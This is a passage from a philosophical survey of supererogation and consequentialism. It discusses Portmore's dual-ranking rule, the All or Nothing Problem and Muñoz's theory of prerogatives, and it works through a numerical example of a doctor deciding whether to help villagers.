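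Joshua Gert rejects the second premise. He describes a student who cheats in the last exam of a degree to avoid enrolling for another semester. Gert thinks the cheating is wrong but that reason doesn't require the student to refrain. Portmore replies that this is simply a conflict of intuitions. In his view, the moral reasons against cheating make it unreasonable when so little is at stake. When cheating would be reasonable, such as when someone's life depends on it, he thinks it is also permissible.

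If Portmore is right that staying can't be wrong whenever the doctor has sufficient reason to stay, the second ranking does more than make room for supererogation. But he concedes that intuitions about which outcomes people ought to prefer don't motivate the move from one ranking to two. He also has no general account of what people have reason to want, and claims only that his theory *can* fit common sense. The multiplier of 3 is therefore an assumption about how strong the doctor's reasons are, and any figure below 2.5 would make Stay wrong.

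### When helping costs nothing

The rule permits people to do less than the morally best act only when something else favours doing less. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* reports a case from Ferry in which nothing else favours doing less. You see a book on sale and think of buying it for a friend. Giving the unexpected present would bring you both joy. Suppose your friend would gain 3 units and you would gain 1, even after paying for the book. Buying it scores 3 on the moral ranking and 6 overall, and not buying it scores 0 on both. Under the rule, then, you have a duty to buy the book, although this seems to be just the kind of thing nobody has to do.

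Suikkanen's example is even more trivial. A couple are choosing between two television programmes that they would both enjoy, but both would enjoy the same one slightly more. That programme ranks higher by both standards, so watching the other is wrong. *Consequentialist Options* argues that earlier consequentialist explanations of this kind of freedom are unsatisfactory, and appeals instead to the value of having a choice.

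Portmore develops the view into what he calls *commonsense consequentialism*, which applies the two rankings to complete courses of action. A particular act is permissible if it is part of a permissible course. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* describes this as abandoning the dual-ranking view, but Portmore's own summary keeps both rankings. Permissibility may depend on whether someone strikes a reasonable balance over time between helping others and pursuing their own interests. This makes it easier to explain why you can spend a particular evening at home when you could be volunteering.

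Looking at your whole life doesn't help with the book, however. For any course of action in which you don't buy it, there is another that is the same except that you do. The second is better for both your friend and you, so it ranks higher by both standards.

Duties that can be fulfilled in many ways also complicate the definition of supererogation. In later work on moral latitude, Portmore argues that an optional act can have more moral reason behind it than a permissible alternative and still not be supererogatory. Suppose you have to spend some of your evenings helping people, but you can choose which evenings. Helping on Monday is optional, and there is more moral reason to do it than to relax. But if you then relax for the rest of the month, you may have done no more than your duty, or even less.

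### Heroes who couldn't have lived with themselves

People who perform heroic acts often say that they couldn't have lived with themselves otherwise, and many report deep satisfaction afterwards. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* points out that these feelings may give them more reason overall to act heroically, in which case the rule makes their heroism a duty.

Suppose guilt would reduce the doctor's welfare at home from 10 to 8. Stay then scores 24 overall, while Go still scores 26, so the doctor has to go. A colleague who would feel no guilt can stay, because Stay still scores 30 for her. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* objects that the colleague's "less developed moral conscience gets her off the hook".

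Some philosophers accept this result, which at least vindicates heroes who say they had no choice. But it gets the order of explanation wrong. The doctor would feel guilty because staying at home seems wrong to them, yet on the dual-ranking view, staying may be wrong only because they would feel guilty. A mistaken belief about duty could then become true by causing enough distress.

A defender could exclude guilt from the overall score when the act would otherwise be permissible. This seems reasonable for guilt that rests on a mistake, but satisfaction is harder to exclude. If helping the villagers would give the doctor's life a meaning it had lacked, that is an ordinary benefit to the doctor. Yet it is strange that people should have more duties because they find sacrifice fulfilling.

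### Is heroism unreasonable?

In the original case, the doctor who goes chooses an act that scores 26 overall when another act scores 30. Postow (2005), in *Supererogation Again*, objects that Portmore's 2003 account makes every supererogatory act contrary to the balance of reasons. Portmore had admitted that it is "always irrational" in this sense to perform one. He thought this was unavoidable because moral reasons produce a requirement unless there is a decisive reason to do something else.

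Postow finds this hard to accept, since going to help the villagers doesn't seem irrational. It would also be odd for morality to encourage people to act against reason when the theory limits moral requirements in order to make them fit with reason. Kagan raised a similar objection against Nagel.

The 2011 rule is less vulnerable than the earlier account because it doesn't require a decisive reason to stay. Staying is permissible as long as there isn't more reason overall to go. If the villagers stand to gain exactly 24, both acts score 30 overall, and the doctor can go without acting against reason. If they stand to gain any less, the heroic doctor still acts against the balance of reasons.

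Postow considers a suggestion by Valerie Tiberius that no correct ranking exists between personal goals and impersonal goods such as human happiness. Neither going nor staying would then be contrary to reason, but neither would letting vast numbers of people suffer to avoid the slightest setback to one's own plans. Postow argues that rule-consequentialists can do better by including a rule that some acts are supererogatory and deserve great esteem. Contractualists, who base morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, can adopt a similar principle. Either gives people an extra moral reason to perform these acts, and sometimes that reason will be decisive, so supererogatory acts are not contrary to reason by definition. Still, for any particular doctor, either going or staying goes against the balance of reasons unless the reasons on each side are equally strong.

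A more limited kind of incomparability would answer the objection better. Suppose the doctor's welfare may count anywhere between one and three times as much as other people's, and no exact figure is correct. Go scores higher, 22 to 10, if it counts once, but Stay scores higher, 30 to 26, if it counts three times. Suppose also that there is more reason to do one act than another only if it scores higher at every acceptable weight. Neither Go nor Stay does, so the doctor can reasonably do either. Saving a million people would score higher at every weight, and so would pressing the button. The theory then has no single overall score, but it no longer implies that the heroic doctor is unreasonable.

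### Reasons that favour without requiring

The case of buying the book for your friend needs a different solution, because nothing counts against buying it. Perhaps some moral reasons make an act better without having any power to make it a duty.

Horgan and Timmons say that such reasons *confer merit* on acts. In one of their examples, Olivia considers phoning Mary as a kindness. If she doesn't, and her husband asks why, she can say that she just didn't feel like it. This explains why she didn't phone, but it isn't an excuse, and she doesn't need one. Phoning for that reason would have been admirable, but the reason never created a duty that something else had to outweigh.

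This is a stronger kind of supererogation than the dual-ranking rule provides. On that rule, the doctor would have to go to the village if the loss weren't so great. Horgan and Timmons call such cases *quasi-supererogation*, because there are moral reasons for requiring the act, but other reasons prevent it from being required. They reserve "supererogation" for acts like Olivia's, which aren't even presumptively required.

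*Supererogation and Consequentialism* reports that Portmore also came to accept moral reasons with no requiring strength. He can then say that your friend's joy favours buying the book without requiring it, and that the couple can watch either programme. Distinguishing favouring from requiring strength could also help with heroism. Suppose the villagers' recovery favours going with a strength of 30 but has a requiring strength of only 20. If we add 6 to each for the doctor's own welfare, Go has 36 units of favouring strength against 30 for Stay, but only 26 units count towards making Stay wrong, which is too few. The heroic doctor now acts on the balance of reasons, but this creates the opposite difficulty, because the doctor who stays does not.

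Consequentialists need to explain why only some reasons have requiring strength. According to *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, Dreier (2004) suggests in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* that there may be more than one moral point of view, with justice producing requirements and beneficence only making acts better. This is close to Zimmerman's example of promises and help. But it would make pressing the button optional, because the doctor owes the villagers nothing as a matter of justice. If pressing it is a duty, some reasons of beneficence must have requiring strength.

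In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore distinguishes what you ought to do from what others can demand of you. He says you ought to send your mother flowers on Mother's Day, but you must at least send a card. You have most reason to send flowers, but she has a right to demand only the card. An *enticing* reason favours an act without giving anyone sufficient grounds for demanding it. Jonathan Dancy holds that such reasons can make an act the best choice without making it what one ought to do. Portmore disagrees, and thinks an undefeated enticing reason shows what one ought to do, though not what one is obligated to do.

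This fits the cases well. The villagers can demand that the doctor press a button, but your friend can't demand a book. But it has the same problem as attempts to base duty on fitting blame. We need to know what people can rightfully demand before we can tell which reasons require us to act, and the ranking of consequences doesn't settle that.

### Is this still a maximizing theory?

Portmore's rule keeps the form of the maximizing rule, because an act is permissible if and only if no alternative ranks higher. One act ranks above another when it is higher on both underlying rankings, so when Go is higher on one and Stay on the other, neither ranks higher overall. This resembles the view that Go and Stay are incomparable, except that Go is still *morally* better, because it is higher on the moral ranking.

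But if even Kant's theory can take the form, as Zimmerman suggests, then keeping it shows very little. Maximizing consequentialists were distinguished by their claim that an act is wrong whenever another has better consequences. The dual-ranking rule permits Stay even though Go has better consequences, by 22 to 10. A review of Portmore's 2011 book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, says he understands consequentialism as fundamentally a conception of practical reason, not a theory of value. Anyone who thinks consequentialism is fundamentally about making the world impersonally as good as possible will see the rule as a departure from it.

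A maximizer could keep more of the original view by using total welfare as the moral score. Portmore describes a moral reason to promote total welfare and an additional, non-moral reason to promote one's own. Stay then scores 10 morally and 30 overall, while Go scores 22 morally and 26 overall. Both are permissible, and Go is better by the measure the utilitarian cares about. The maximizer can still say that the doctor *morally ought* to produce the most good, as long as this "ought" doesn't express a requirement.

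The choice of moral score makes a difference to inefficient sacrifices:

| Villagers' gain | Moral score is villagers' welfare | Moral score is total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go is supererogatory | Go is wrong |
| 20 | Go is supererogatory | Go is supererogatory |
| 30 | Go is required | Go is required |

If the villagers gain 5 and the moral score is total welfare, Go loses to Stay on both rankings, by 7 to 10 morally and by 11 to 30 overall. With this score, there is room for supererogation only when the villagers gain more than 8 and no more than 24. If the moral score is instead the villagers' welfare, there is more room, but the doctor then morally ought to give up 8 units to provide 1 for someone else, which no utilitarian believes.

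On either version, the villagers' recovery makes Go morally better and also helps determine whether Stay is wrong. Zimmerman thought that no value could directly do both. The dual-ranking rule suggests that the division he called for can be less strict. The two standards can share a value, as long as something else, such as the doctor's own good, counts differently in determining what is permissible.

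## Checking the proposals in choices with more than two options

A theory can be right about Stay and Go for the wrong reason. Stay might be permissible because it is good enough, because going would take a large sacrifice, or because nobody ever has to help strangers. These explanations give the same verdict when there are only two options, but they can give different verdicts when there is a third.

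Suppose the doctor could also go to the village, treat the sicker half of the patients, and then stop:

| Act | Doctor | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Treat half | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Go | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The doctor loses 8 units by making the trip, and treating every patient adds nothing to that loss. Most people think the doctor may stay at home, and that going and treating everyone is supererogatory. But they also think it would be wrong to go and treat only half the patients.

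"Treat half" here means treating half and no more. A doctor who treats everyone also treats the first half, which is not wrong. Portmore avoids this confusion with the idea of a *maximal* option, one described so fully that no other option entails it.

### The All or Nothing Problem

Joe Horton made cases like this well known in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), although Derek Parfit had discussed one in 1982. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out Horton's example. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Two claims seem plausible:

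1. It is permissible to do nothing, because saving anyone would take such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would take no larger a sacrifice.

Now suppose you dislike one of the children. You are willing to save the other, but you aren't going to save both. Horton thinks claims 1 and 2 then seem to imply that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. This is hard to believe, because it means you would have a moral reason not to save a life.

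The inference depends on the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. Muñoz discusses a version on which there is always more reason to do a permissible act than a wrong alternative. This version implies that the doctor has more reason to leave the whole village untreated than to treat half of it, even though the principle sounds undeniable when stated generally.

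Maximizers avoid this problem because, as Pummer notes, they reject claim 1. On their view, Stay and Treat half are both wrong, but Treat half is better. If a doctor refuses to treat everyone, maximizers can therefore sensibly advise treating half. The problem arises only for people who want Stay to be permissible, which includes everyone who wants Go to be supererogatory.

### Running the theories on three options

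| Theory | Stay | Treat half | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Maximizing | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Satisficing, with a threshold of 10 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Limited effort | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Dual ranking | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Reasons that never require | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
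| Ought and must | Depends on what is acceptable | Depends on what is acceptable | Permissible |

Satisficing does worst. Any threshold low enough to permit Stay, at 10, also permits Treat half, at 14. Treat half is then optional and better than a permissible alternative, so it counts as supererogatory, even though a doctor who chooses it leaves patients to suffer for no reason.

The scalar view ranks Treat half 4 units above Stay and 8 below Go. This ranking seems right, but the view can't count Treat half as wrong and Stay as permissible.

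Chappell's limit on effort gives the common-sense verdicts if both trips take 50 units of willpower. Go does more good than Treat half and takes no more effort, so Treat half is wrong. But if treating the remaining patients would take one more unit, Treat half becomes permissible, because Chappell's rule lets people decline any act that takes more willpower than both their limit and the act they choose. This is hard to accept, because the doctor would have to make the same small effort for the same patients if they lived next door.

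According to an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of The All or Nothing Problem*, Christian Barry and Seth Lazar (2024) examine three approaches. One of them, Symmetry, would rule this out. Under Symmetry, if you have to bear a certain cost to provide a certain benefit when nothing else is at stake, you also have to bear that cost for that benefit on top of a supererogatory sacrifice.

The dual-ranking rule does better. As before, let the moral score be the villagers' welfare, and let the overall score add three times the doctor's welfare:

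| Act | Moral score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 30 |
| Treat half | 12 | 18 |
| Go | 20 | 26 |

Go ranks above Treat half on both standards, so Treat half is wrong. No option ranks above Stay overall, and none ranks above Go morally, so Stay and Go are both permissible. These verdicts would be the same if Go were slightly worse for the doctor. If treating everyone left the doctor with 1 unit instead of 2, Go would score 23 overall, still above Treat half's 18.

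McNamara's model of "ought" and "must" can represent the common-sense view by classing Treat half as unacceptable, but as with Stay and Go, it doesn't explain why an act is acceptable or not.

If duty is based on fitting blame, we also need to explain why someone who did more good should deserve blame when someone who did less would not. People might well blame a doctor who treated half the village and walked away from the other patients, but not one who never left home, even though the first doctor also gave up more to help.

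Rule-consequentialists have an answer, but it depends on how doctors would respond to a rule against treating only half their patients. Suppose that, if permitted, ten doctors in each generation would treat half, for a net gain of 4 each compared with staying at home. The rule might persuade some of them to treat everyone, for a net gain of 12 each, and lead the rest to stay at home. If it persuades four, the total gain rises from 40 to 48, but if it persuades only three, the total falls to 36, and the best code would permit doctors to leave half their patients untreated.

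### Reasons that favour more than they require

If helping strangers makes an act better but never makes it a duty, the needs of the untreated patients can't make "Treat half" wrong. Muñoz considers this a special case of the familiar objection that such a theory lets people refuse to help even when helping requires no sacrifice.

Margaret Little and Coleen Macnamara suggest a more moderate view. Reasons to save lives do require us to act, but they favour acting more strongly than they require it. Cheap rescues can then be duties and costly ones optional. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz argue that this still isn't enough to handle Horton's case. Applied to the doctor, their argument runs as follows:

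1. Treat half is at least as good as Stay, so reasons favour it at least as strongly.
2. Suppose reasons justify an act exactly as strongly as they favour it. Then Treat half is at least as well justified as Stay.
3. Go makes Treat half wrong, so the requiring strength of Go is greater than the justifying strength of Treat half.
4. Go doesn't make Stay wrong, so the requiring strength of Go is no greater than the justifying strength of Stay.
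5. So Stay is better justified than Treat half, which contradicts step 2.

The earlier numbers for this kind of view gave Stay a favouring strength of 30 and Go a requiring strength of 26. On the same scale, Treat half has a favouring strength of 24 (12 × 1.5, plus 6 for the doctor's own welfare). Treat half is then wrong and Stay is permissible, as they should be. But the theory gets these verdicts only by making Stay, which helps nobody, better than Treat half, by 30 to 24.

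To avoid this, something has to justify staying at home without making it a better thing to do.

### Prerogatives

Muñoz calls these justifications *prerogatives*. Reasons favour, justify and require, but a prerogative only justifies. An option is wrong if there is more reason to do some alternative than there is reason and prerogative combined to do the option itself. Muñoz gives these weights for Horton's case:

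| | Do nothing | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is permissible because its combined weight of 11 is greater than the reason to save two, which is 10. Saving one is wrong because its combined weight is only 5. Yet saving one is better than doing nothing, because there is more reason to do it.

The prerogative justifies only the option in which you keep your arms. It can't help justify saving only one child, because you lose your arms whether you save one or two.

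Prerogatives count toward justifying an option, but not toward making other options wrong. So we can't just add up each column and choose the highest total, since that would make it wrong to save anyone. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz borrow an analogy from Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert, who compare reasons to forces acting on an object and prerogatives to friction, which can stop the object from moving but can't push it anywhere.

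The numbers are only illustrative. If each additional child added 5 to the weight of the reasons, saving three would have a weight of 15, and you would have to give up your arms. Someone who thinks that is too demanding can make the prerogative larger. But an unlimited prerogative would let people keep their arms rather than save a million lives, and the theory of prerogatives doesn't determine where the limit is.

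The dual-ranking view can reach similar verdicts without prerogatives, but it has more trouble with Stay and Treat half. On the overall ranking, Stay scores 30 and Treat half scores 18, so there is more reason, all things considered, to help nobody than to treat half. Muñoz points out that Parfit's idea of *parity* would solve this. Two options are on a par when we can compare them but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

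The result is the same if, as suggested earlier, no exact weight between one and three is correct for the doctor's welfare. Treat half scores 14 to Stay's 10 at the lowest weight, but 18 to Stay's 30 at the highest, so neither is better overall. Go scores higher than Treat half at every weight. This explains why only Treat half is wrong, and it no longer implies that helping nobody is better than helping half the village. But it also doesn't imply that helping half is better overall, and that is one of Muñoz's reasons for preferring prerogatives.

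### Can a wrong act be better than a permissible one?

Muñoz rejects the principle behind Horton's problem because he thinks there are two things to measure. The principle would be true if "wrong" meant "below a certain point on a single scale". Other philosophers have tried to keep the principle, or at least to explain why rejecting it sounds odd.

**Horton** makes your duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to save either child, you may do nothing. But if you are willing to give up your arms to save one, you can't reasonably cite that loss to justify not saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one.

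This solution would have a serious drawback for anyone trying to make room for supererogation. Pummer points out that everyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who does so goes beyond duty. Horton accepts this and suggests that supererogation concerns which sacrifices people are willing to make. But the doctor who goes to the village would still be doing only what duty requires.

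Pummer also describes someone who is equally willing to give up their arms and to keep them, and who keeps them. Horton's view implies that this person acts wrongly, while someone who never considered helping does nothing wrong. It seems unfair to hold the more selfish person to a lower standard.

**Portmore**, according to Muñoz, denies that there is more moral reason to save one child than to save none. He thinks moral reasons must always favour a permissible act over a wrong one, or else permissions couldn't depend on reasons. But that seems false under his own dual-ranking rule. Treat half scores 12 morally and Stay scores 0, yet Treat half is wrong because Go ranks higher on both standards. Permissibility still depends on reasons, through how each act compares with *every* alternative.

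**Tucker**, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, thinks adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. If Stay and Treat half are the only options, Treat half is supererogatory and therefore better. Once the doctor can also treat everyone, Treat half becomes wrong and therefore worse than Stay. On this view, reasons can *commend* one act more than another, but this affects which act is better only when both are permissible or both are wrong.

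Tucker's main argument is that morality would otherwise give conflicting guidance. Telling someone "don't do it" while also recommending it sounds incoherent. Tucker compares morality to two parents. The father tells their child to wash one of the cars and not to do the dishes. The mother says that doing the dishes would be better than washing the father's car, but that washing her car would be best. The child can satisfy both by washing the mother's car, but the parents still disagree.

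This conflict is less serious than it looks. Treat half is wrong because the doctor could choose Go and treat everyone, but it is still better than Stay, which treats nobody. A maximizer also has a particular reason to reject the reversal. If consequences determine which acts are better, Treat half is better than Stay, by 14 to 10, whether or not the doctor has a third option.

There is still a practical problem when the doctor has firmly decided not to treat everyone. If treating half is wrong and staying at home is permissible, it seems that the doctor should stay at home.

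Pummer addresses this with *conditional permissions*. If you aren't going to save both children, you may save one or save none. This only removes the suggestion that a person who won't save both should save neither. It doesn't make it permissible to save only one, just as "if you are going to murder someone, do it gently" doesn't make it permissible to murder gently.

Pummer supports this with a more extreme case. You can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same children and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. It seems permissible to do nothing but wrong to press the first button, since that lets the other child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that they ought to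 let the hundred children die as well.

Tucker can accept this conclusion. On his view, treating half is worse than staying, but it is better on the condition that the doctor won't treat everyone. Maximizers still disagree that this condition changes the ranking, since they hold that treating half is better than staying whether or not the doctor will treat everyone.

### When a promise is at stake

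Frances Kamm had already raised a different puzzle in 1985. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way you could save someone's life at great cost to yourself. As Muñoz explains, three judgments about pairs of options seem right:

- You may do nothing instead of saving the life, because of the cost.
- You may save the life instead of keeping your promise.
- You may not do nothing instead of keeping your promise.

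This is strange if permissibility works like height. If Ann is at least as tall as Bob, and Bob is at least as tall as Carol, then Ann is at least as tall as Carol. But here it is permissible to do nothing rather than save the life, and permissible to save the life rather than keep the promise, yet impermissible to do nothing rather than keep the promise.

The doctor's three options already have this feature. When only two options are available, the doctor may treat half instead of staying, and may stay instead of treating everyone, but may not treat half instead of treating everyone. So if supererogation depends on two factors, we should expect some intransitivity.

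Kamm's case is also harder because a prerogative of fixed size would protect doing nothing from every alternative. If keeping the promise had a weight of 3, the combined weight of 11 for doing nothing would make it permissible to sit at home while your friend waited. Muñoz concludes that prerogatives must be comparative. Saving the life would harm you and having lunch wouldn't, so you have a strong prerogative to do nothing *rather than save the life* but none to do nothing *rather than keep your promise*.

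Kamm's own solution is that the reasons to keep a promise have more power to require, while the reasons to save a life have more power to justify. Archer's solution to Dorsey's puzzle about Gus and Stan has a similar structure. Muñoz objects that both would permit the half-hearted rescue. In the earlier numbers for Archer's view, saving ten people had a requiring strength of 50 and a justifying strength of 90. If these strengths are proportional to the number of lives, saving nine people has a justifying strength of 81. That exceeds the requiring strength of saving ten, so saving nine would be permissible even when saving ten requires no greater sacrifice.

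### Why one scale is not enough

Combining the two puzzles gives a general argument against putting all the options on a single scale. Suppose the doctor has promised to see a patient near home, who would gain 3 units, and that keeping the appointment would cost the doctor nothing:

| Act | Doctor | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep appointment | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Treat half | 2 | 12 | 14 |
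| Go | 2 | 20 | 22 |

If we compare these options in pairs, Stay is wrong when the alternative is Keep appointment, and Treat half is wrong when the alternative is Go. In every other pair, either option seems permissible. For example, the doctor may keep the appointment instead of going to the village, or break it to treat half the villagers.

No cutoff on the scale of total welfare can produce these verdicts, since Treat half is wrong and Keep appointment is permissible although its total is lower. A more flexible proposal gives each option a *range* on a single scale, and makes an option wrong when its whole range lies below the range of some alternative. This can handle the original three options, if Stay has a wide range that overlaps both of the others. But Muñoz points out that it can't handle all four:

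1. The whole range for Keep appointment must lie above the top of the range for Stay.
2. The whole range for Go must lie above the top of the range for Treat half.
3. Either the top of Stay is at least as high as the top of Treat half, or it is lower.
4. If it is at least as high, Keep appointment also lies wholly above Treat half. The doctor would then have to keep the appointment instead of treating half the village.
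5. If it is lower, Go also lies wholly above Stay. The doctor would then have to go to the village instead of staying at home.

Both results contradict the judgments we started with. The argument doesn't depend on how anyone measures goodness, so a better theory of value wouldn't help.

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by considering how reasons are weighed. In *Weighing Reasons Against*, Tucker (2021) describes the usual picture, which compares weighing reasons to using a pair of scales. On this picture, a reason can justify an act only to the extent that it also requires it. In *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons*, Tucker argues that allowing weights to be on a par solves only one of two paradoxes facing views that give each reason a single weight. Solving both requires giving reasons at least two weights that can differ, such as a justifying weight and a requiring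 weight.

The dual-ranking rule passes the four-option test. Keep appointment beats Stay on both rankings, scoring 3 morally and 33 overall against Stay's 0 and 30. Go still beats Treat half on both, and in every other pair each option wins on one ranking. The rule doesn't need a special principle about comparative prerogatives, because the doctor's welfare is the same in Stay and Keep appointment and so gives no reason to prefer either.

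### What a maximizer can accept

A maximizer can keep total welfare as the only measure of which acts are morally better and add a comparative prerogative. Suppose that when the doctor compares two options, the one that leaves the doctor better off gets two extra units of weight for each unit of difference. Stay leaves the doctor 8 units better off than Go, so its weight rises from 10 to 26 and beats Go's 22. Treat half leaves the doctor no better off than Go, so it loses by 14 to 22 and is wrong. Stay also leaves the doctor no better off than Keep appointment, so it loses to that option by 10 to 13.

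This is Scheffler's multiplier with a value of 3, applied to one pair of options at a time. It gives the right verdicts in all the cases above. The maximizer can still say that the doctor ought to Go and that treating half the village would be better than treating nobody.

Besides the claim that the best act is always required, the maximizer has to give up the principle that wrong acts are always worse than permissible ones. The maximizer also has to give up the principle that a new option can't make just one of two permissible options wrong, which the economist Amartya Sen calls property β. Adding Go to a choice between Stay and Treat half makes just one of them wrong. Muñoz thinks this is no great loss, because we can keep the more plausible principle that taking options away never makes a permissible act wrong. Both the prerogative and the dual-ranking rule respect that principle, since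 they compare options in pairs.

Inefficient sacrifices are still wrong on this view, because no prerogative permits them. A further prerogative to favour others over oneself could permit them, but it wouldn't make them morally better by the maximizer's measure.

Kagan's objection about harming people also applies here, because this prerogative depends only on gains and losses. Muñoz considers a version of Dorsey's puzzle with three options: leave a stranger, Roy, alone, beat him up and use his money to save ten lives, or beat him up and buy a car. Comparing gains and losses doesn't explain why the last option is wrong, because leaving Roy alone means giving up the car. Muñoz suggests that prerogatives to pursue our own interests don't allow us to violate other people's rights. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can't say this without adding rights to the theory.

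## Deciding whether supererogation is basic or derived

The repairs that best handled the doctor's choices all added something to the ranking of consequences, such as a second ranking or a prerogative to avoid a loss. Going to the village is then supererogatory because of how going and staying compare by these different measures. Someone could object that these repairs only construct an imitation of supererogation from other concepts, rather than recognizing supererogation itself.

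The complaint assumes that supererogation is basic, which could mean any of three things:

- Nobody can define it in other moral terms.
- When an act is supererogatory, this isn't because of other moral facts.
- The value of supererogatory acts is itself a reason to limit duty, so the limits don't need another source.

Something can be derived in some of these senses but not in others. A gift, for example, is something you hand over without owing it, and whether you have given one depends on who owned and owed what. So gifts are derived in the first two senses. But someone could argue that societies should have private property partly so that people can be generous. The value of gifts would then help to justify the system of property that makes them possible.

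### Going beyond duty without deserving praise

The working definition makes supererogation derived in the first sense, since it defines supererogatory acts only in terms of being optional and morally better. Many philosophers want to add a condition about praise. McNamara describes what he calls the standard analysis, on which an act is supererogatory if and only if it is optional, the agent deserves praise for doing it, and the agent wouldn't deserve blame for not doing it. He argues that this analysis is wrong, and that going beyond the call of duty is a different and more fundamental notion than supererogation.

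An act can go beyond duty without being supererogatory in the traditional sense. Suppose a man rescues an infant from a burning building when nobody was required to try. He does it to recover his plans for blowing up a busload of schoolchildren, which he thinks are hidden in the infant's nappy. He has done more good than he had to, but he deserves no praise. Or suppose a Pharisee misremembers his promise and hands over an extra pound of wheat. He means no harm, but he would demand the pound back if he discovered the mistake.

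We can also tell that an option would go beyond duty without knowing anything about the agent's motives, whereas on the standard analysis we would need to know those motives to tell that taking it would be supererogatory.

An act can also pass the standard analysis without going beyond duty. McNamara imagines a soldier guarding a camp who may hold either of two positions. The first protects the camp better, and the second is slightly safer for her. When the enemy attacks, she holds the second, and perhaps dies doing so, although she could have run away. She deserves praise. Her act was optional, because she could have held the first position, and nobody would have blamed her for doing that instead. But holding the second position was the least she could permissibly do.

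McNamara therefore adds that an act is supererogatory only if doing the minimum rules it out. It isn't enough that the minimum could be done without the act. If there were two equally good fallback positions, holding either one would be only the minimum, but it would meet this weaker condition because the soldier could hold the other instead. On his final definition, an act is supererogatory if and only if it goes beyond the call of duty, the agent deserves praise for it, and the agent wouldn't deserve blame for omitting it.

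This definition uses the idea of going beyond the call, which depends on the idea of the least that morality allows. To identify this minimum, we have to know both what is required and how the permissible acts rank.

The working definition is close to McNamara's notion of going beyond the call, so a maximizer has to account for going beyond the call whether or not we call it supererogation. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz think that disputes about extra conditions, such as a noble motive, are partly verbal. The substantive question is how it could be permissible to do the worse of two things. McNamara gives another reason to start with this notion. People deciding what to do usually want to know what is permissible, what is the least they can do and what is best, not how much credit they would deserve.

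### Whether duty comes first

If supererogatory acts go *beyond* duty, it seems we need to understand duty first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joel Feinberg's account includes over-subscription, or doing literally more than duty requires. *Disjunctive duties and supererogatory sets of actions* (Brinkmann 2015) uses the phrase "meritorious non-duty" for acts that are good but in no sense required, which also explains supererogation by contrast with duty. Norcross's scalar view shows the same dependence, since removing duty also removes supererogation.

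But perhaps supererogation needs only some kind of threshold. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* quotes a definition by Rebecca Stangl on which a virtuous act is supererogatory if the agent could have done something less virtuous that would still have been virtuous overall, and not vicious. This definition doesn't mention duty, but it does need a line between acts that are virtuous enough and acts that aren't, and that line has to fall below the most virtuous act.

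Some philosophers make the stronger claim that supererogatory acts are weaker duties, or duties from which people are exempt. John Rawls held that such acts would normally be required if they didn't involve loss or risk to the agent. David Heyd, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, objects that this doesn't fit small favours or forgiveness, which can be easy for anyone, yet people need no excuse for omitting them.

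Rawls's claim fits the doctor better, since most people would presumably say that the doctor would have to go if the trip were safe and effortless. But it doesn't follow that the doctor needs an excuse for staying, because the loss may prevent the duty from arising.

### Limiting duty for the sake of free giving

Heyd thinks supererogation has a value of its own. He asks us to imagine a world in which every good act is obligatory and people do their duty easily, without conflict with their own goals. He thinks this world would lack an important kind of liberty. People give freely on their own initiative, so their giving can express concern for a particular person in a way that paying what they owe can't. Many philosophers think doing your moral duty would lose some of its value if the law enforced it. Heyd thinks giving and forgiving would similarly lose value if morality demanded them.

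Benn (2017), in *Supererogatory Spandrels*, calls this the Intrinsic Value Argument, a name she takes from Kagan. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Supererogatory acts have a special value that obligatory acts lack.
2. This can't be the value of the good they do, because obligatory acts do good too.
3. So it must come from their being optional.
4. Good acts can be optional only if duty has limits.
5. So there is a reason to limit duty.

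Benn says that Michael Clark and Joseph Raz make similar arguments. Clark appeals to people's freedom to plan and choose how to live, and adds that a supererogatory sacrifice is virtuous because the agent makes it freely. Raz appeals to the value of forming plans and ideals and living by them.

The limits on duty could be justified by the value of giving freely, which exists only when somebody gives, or by the value of being free to plan your own life. That freedom has value for the doctor who stays at home, even if nobody ever does anything supererogatory. If it justifies the limits, they exist for the sake of autonomy, and supererogation is a side effect. Only the value of giving freely would make supererogation basic in the third sense.

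Jonathan Dancy replies that being optional might add to an act's value but doesn't explain why the act isn't a duty. The doctor example supports him. Suppose that going freely is worth an extra 3 units, so that Go totals 25 instead of 22. This only gives a maximizer more reason to say that Stay, at 10, is wrong. If Go is then required, it loses the extra 3 units, but its total of 22 is still higher than Stay's 10.

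The argument might work better for moral rules. In the earlier example of a moral code, 90 doctors in each generation went when the code required it and 40 went when the code only recommended it, with a net gain of 12 units per trip. If we ignore the burden of teaching the rules, the recommendation does better only if freedom adds more than 15 units each time a doctor goes (40 × 27 = 1,080 = 90 × 12), which is more than the net good the trip itself does. Dancy also doubts that being optional adds enough value to explain why people think so highly of supererogatory acts.

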